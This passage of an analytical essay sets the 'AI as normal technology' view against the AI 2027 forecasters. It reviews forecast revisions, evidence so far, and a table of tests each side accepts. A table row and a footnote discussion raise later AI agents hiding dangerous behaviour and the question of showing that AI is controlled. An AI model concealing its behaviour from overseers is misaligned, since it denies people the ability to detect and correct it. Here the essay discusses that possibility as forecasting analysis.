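The first rows support Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect that people or physical experiments will remain a bottleneck for some part of the work. The last rows support the AI Futures Project, because removing the final bottlenecks has an enormous effect. The formula also helps explain why the camps agree so much about the next few years. The two futures look similar for a long time and diverge only if AI takes over the last few per cent of the work.

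A reader of the joint article asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it handled 60 to 70 per cent of research tasks while people supplied the creative ideas. If those tasks also took up 60 to 70 per cent of research time, research would become about two and a half to three times as fast. A regulator with a two-year procedure would then face five or six years' worth of progress before a new rule took effect, even though the speedup would not be an explosion.

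Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress should speed up dramatically if the bottlenecks turn out to be easy to remove. This is a second condition for changing their minds, and people could observe it before strong AGI arrived. If agents passed shadow evaluations within a model generation or two, and no new obstacle replaced poor judgement, the normal technology view would be seriously weakened.

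### What would reassure threshold proponents

The AI 2027 team has already pushed back its forecasts for strong AGI in response to evidence. Between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and that November, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. According to the Asterisk article, they changed their estimates because of events since publication and improvements to their forecasting model.

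The forecast dates moved back by two to four years in seven months. Forecasters should revise their estimates, and a median is only the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not. But if the dates kept moving back at that rate, they would never arrive. A fair way to grade the forecast would be to keep the original dates on record and compare each year's events with what the scenario described.

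Comparisons of forecasts with events have given mixed results so far. The AI Futures Project noted in its 2025 reply that the US Defense Department had signed contracts with four leading AI companies more than a year earlier than in the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026 eerily accurate, but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the point about society. His record is therefore better evidence about how capable agents will become than about whether organisations will control them.

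The AI Futures Project expects future systems to need far fewer examples, so slow progress in learning from limited data should also reassure it. The same reader suggested a concrete test of whether an agent can learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If agents still needed thousands of examples after several more generations of models, the case for rapid self-improvement would be weaker.

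In a footnote to the joint article, the AI 2027 team said that people might sensibly hand important responsibilities to AI once researchers had rigorously shown that the systems were aligned or adequately controlled. The team thought nobody was close to that level of assurance. It gave no numerical threshold, but by this standard good evidence of control could lower its concern even if alignment remained unsolved.

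The table collects the main tests. "Cannot fail" marks a statement that either outcome would leave standing.

| Test | Who stated it | Result so far | Does the other side accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Open, with no agreed margin | It disputes the prediction and considers self-improvement more important |
| AI will not beat trained people at persuading others against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Open; charity experiments do not test it | It disputes the prediction |
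| AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Disputed; much use, but little evidence on delegated authority | No, it looks at the most aggressive adopters |
| Research automation will increase gradually | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Consistent with events | Yes, but it predicts the same, so the result favours neither side |
| Strong AGI, built and deployed within a decade, would defeat the normal technology view | Both, 2025 | Not due until 2035 | Yes |
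| AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both, 2025 | Cannot fail, because it claims only a possibility; progress is fast | Yes, but they disagree about what it would mean |
| AI might still book flights unreliably at the end of 2029 | Both, 2025 | Cannot fail; the separate dates for a fix can | Yes |
| Dangerous behaviour becomes visible while still weak | Narayanan and Kapoor | Cannot fail in practice until a catastrophe, unless someone sets a warning time | Partly; threshold proponents expect later agents to hide better |
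| Companies will change their behaviour meaningfully | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026 | Partly met at OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly; some threshold proponents consider even the improved standards too low |
| Agents can carry out open-ended AI research | Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026 | Failed on both papers | Unclear; the AI 2027 team gives weight to benchmarks that are easier to score |
| Self-improvement will begin between 2027 and 2035 | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Not due | Largely; Narayanan and Kapoor say it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong |
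| Researchers can rigorously show that an AI system is aligned or controlled | AI 2027 team, 2025 | Not met | Both want caution until then, but disagree about how far control can go |
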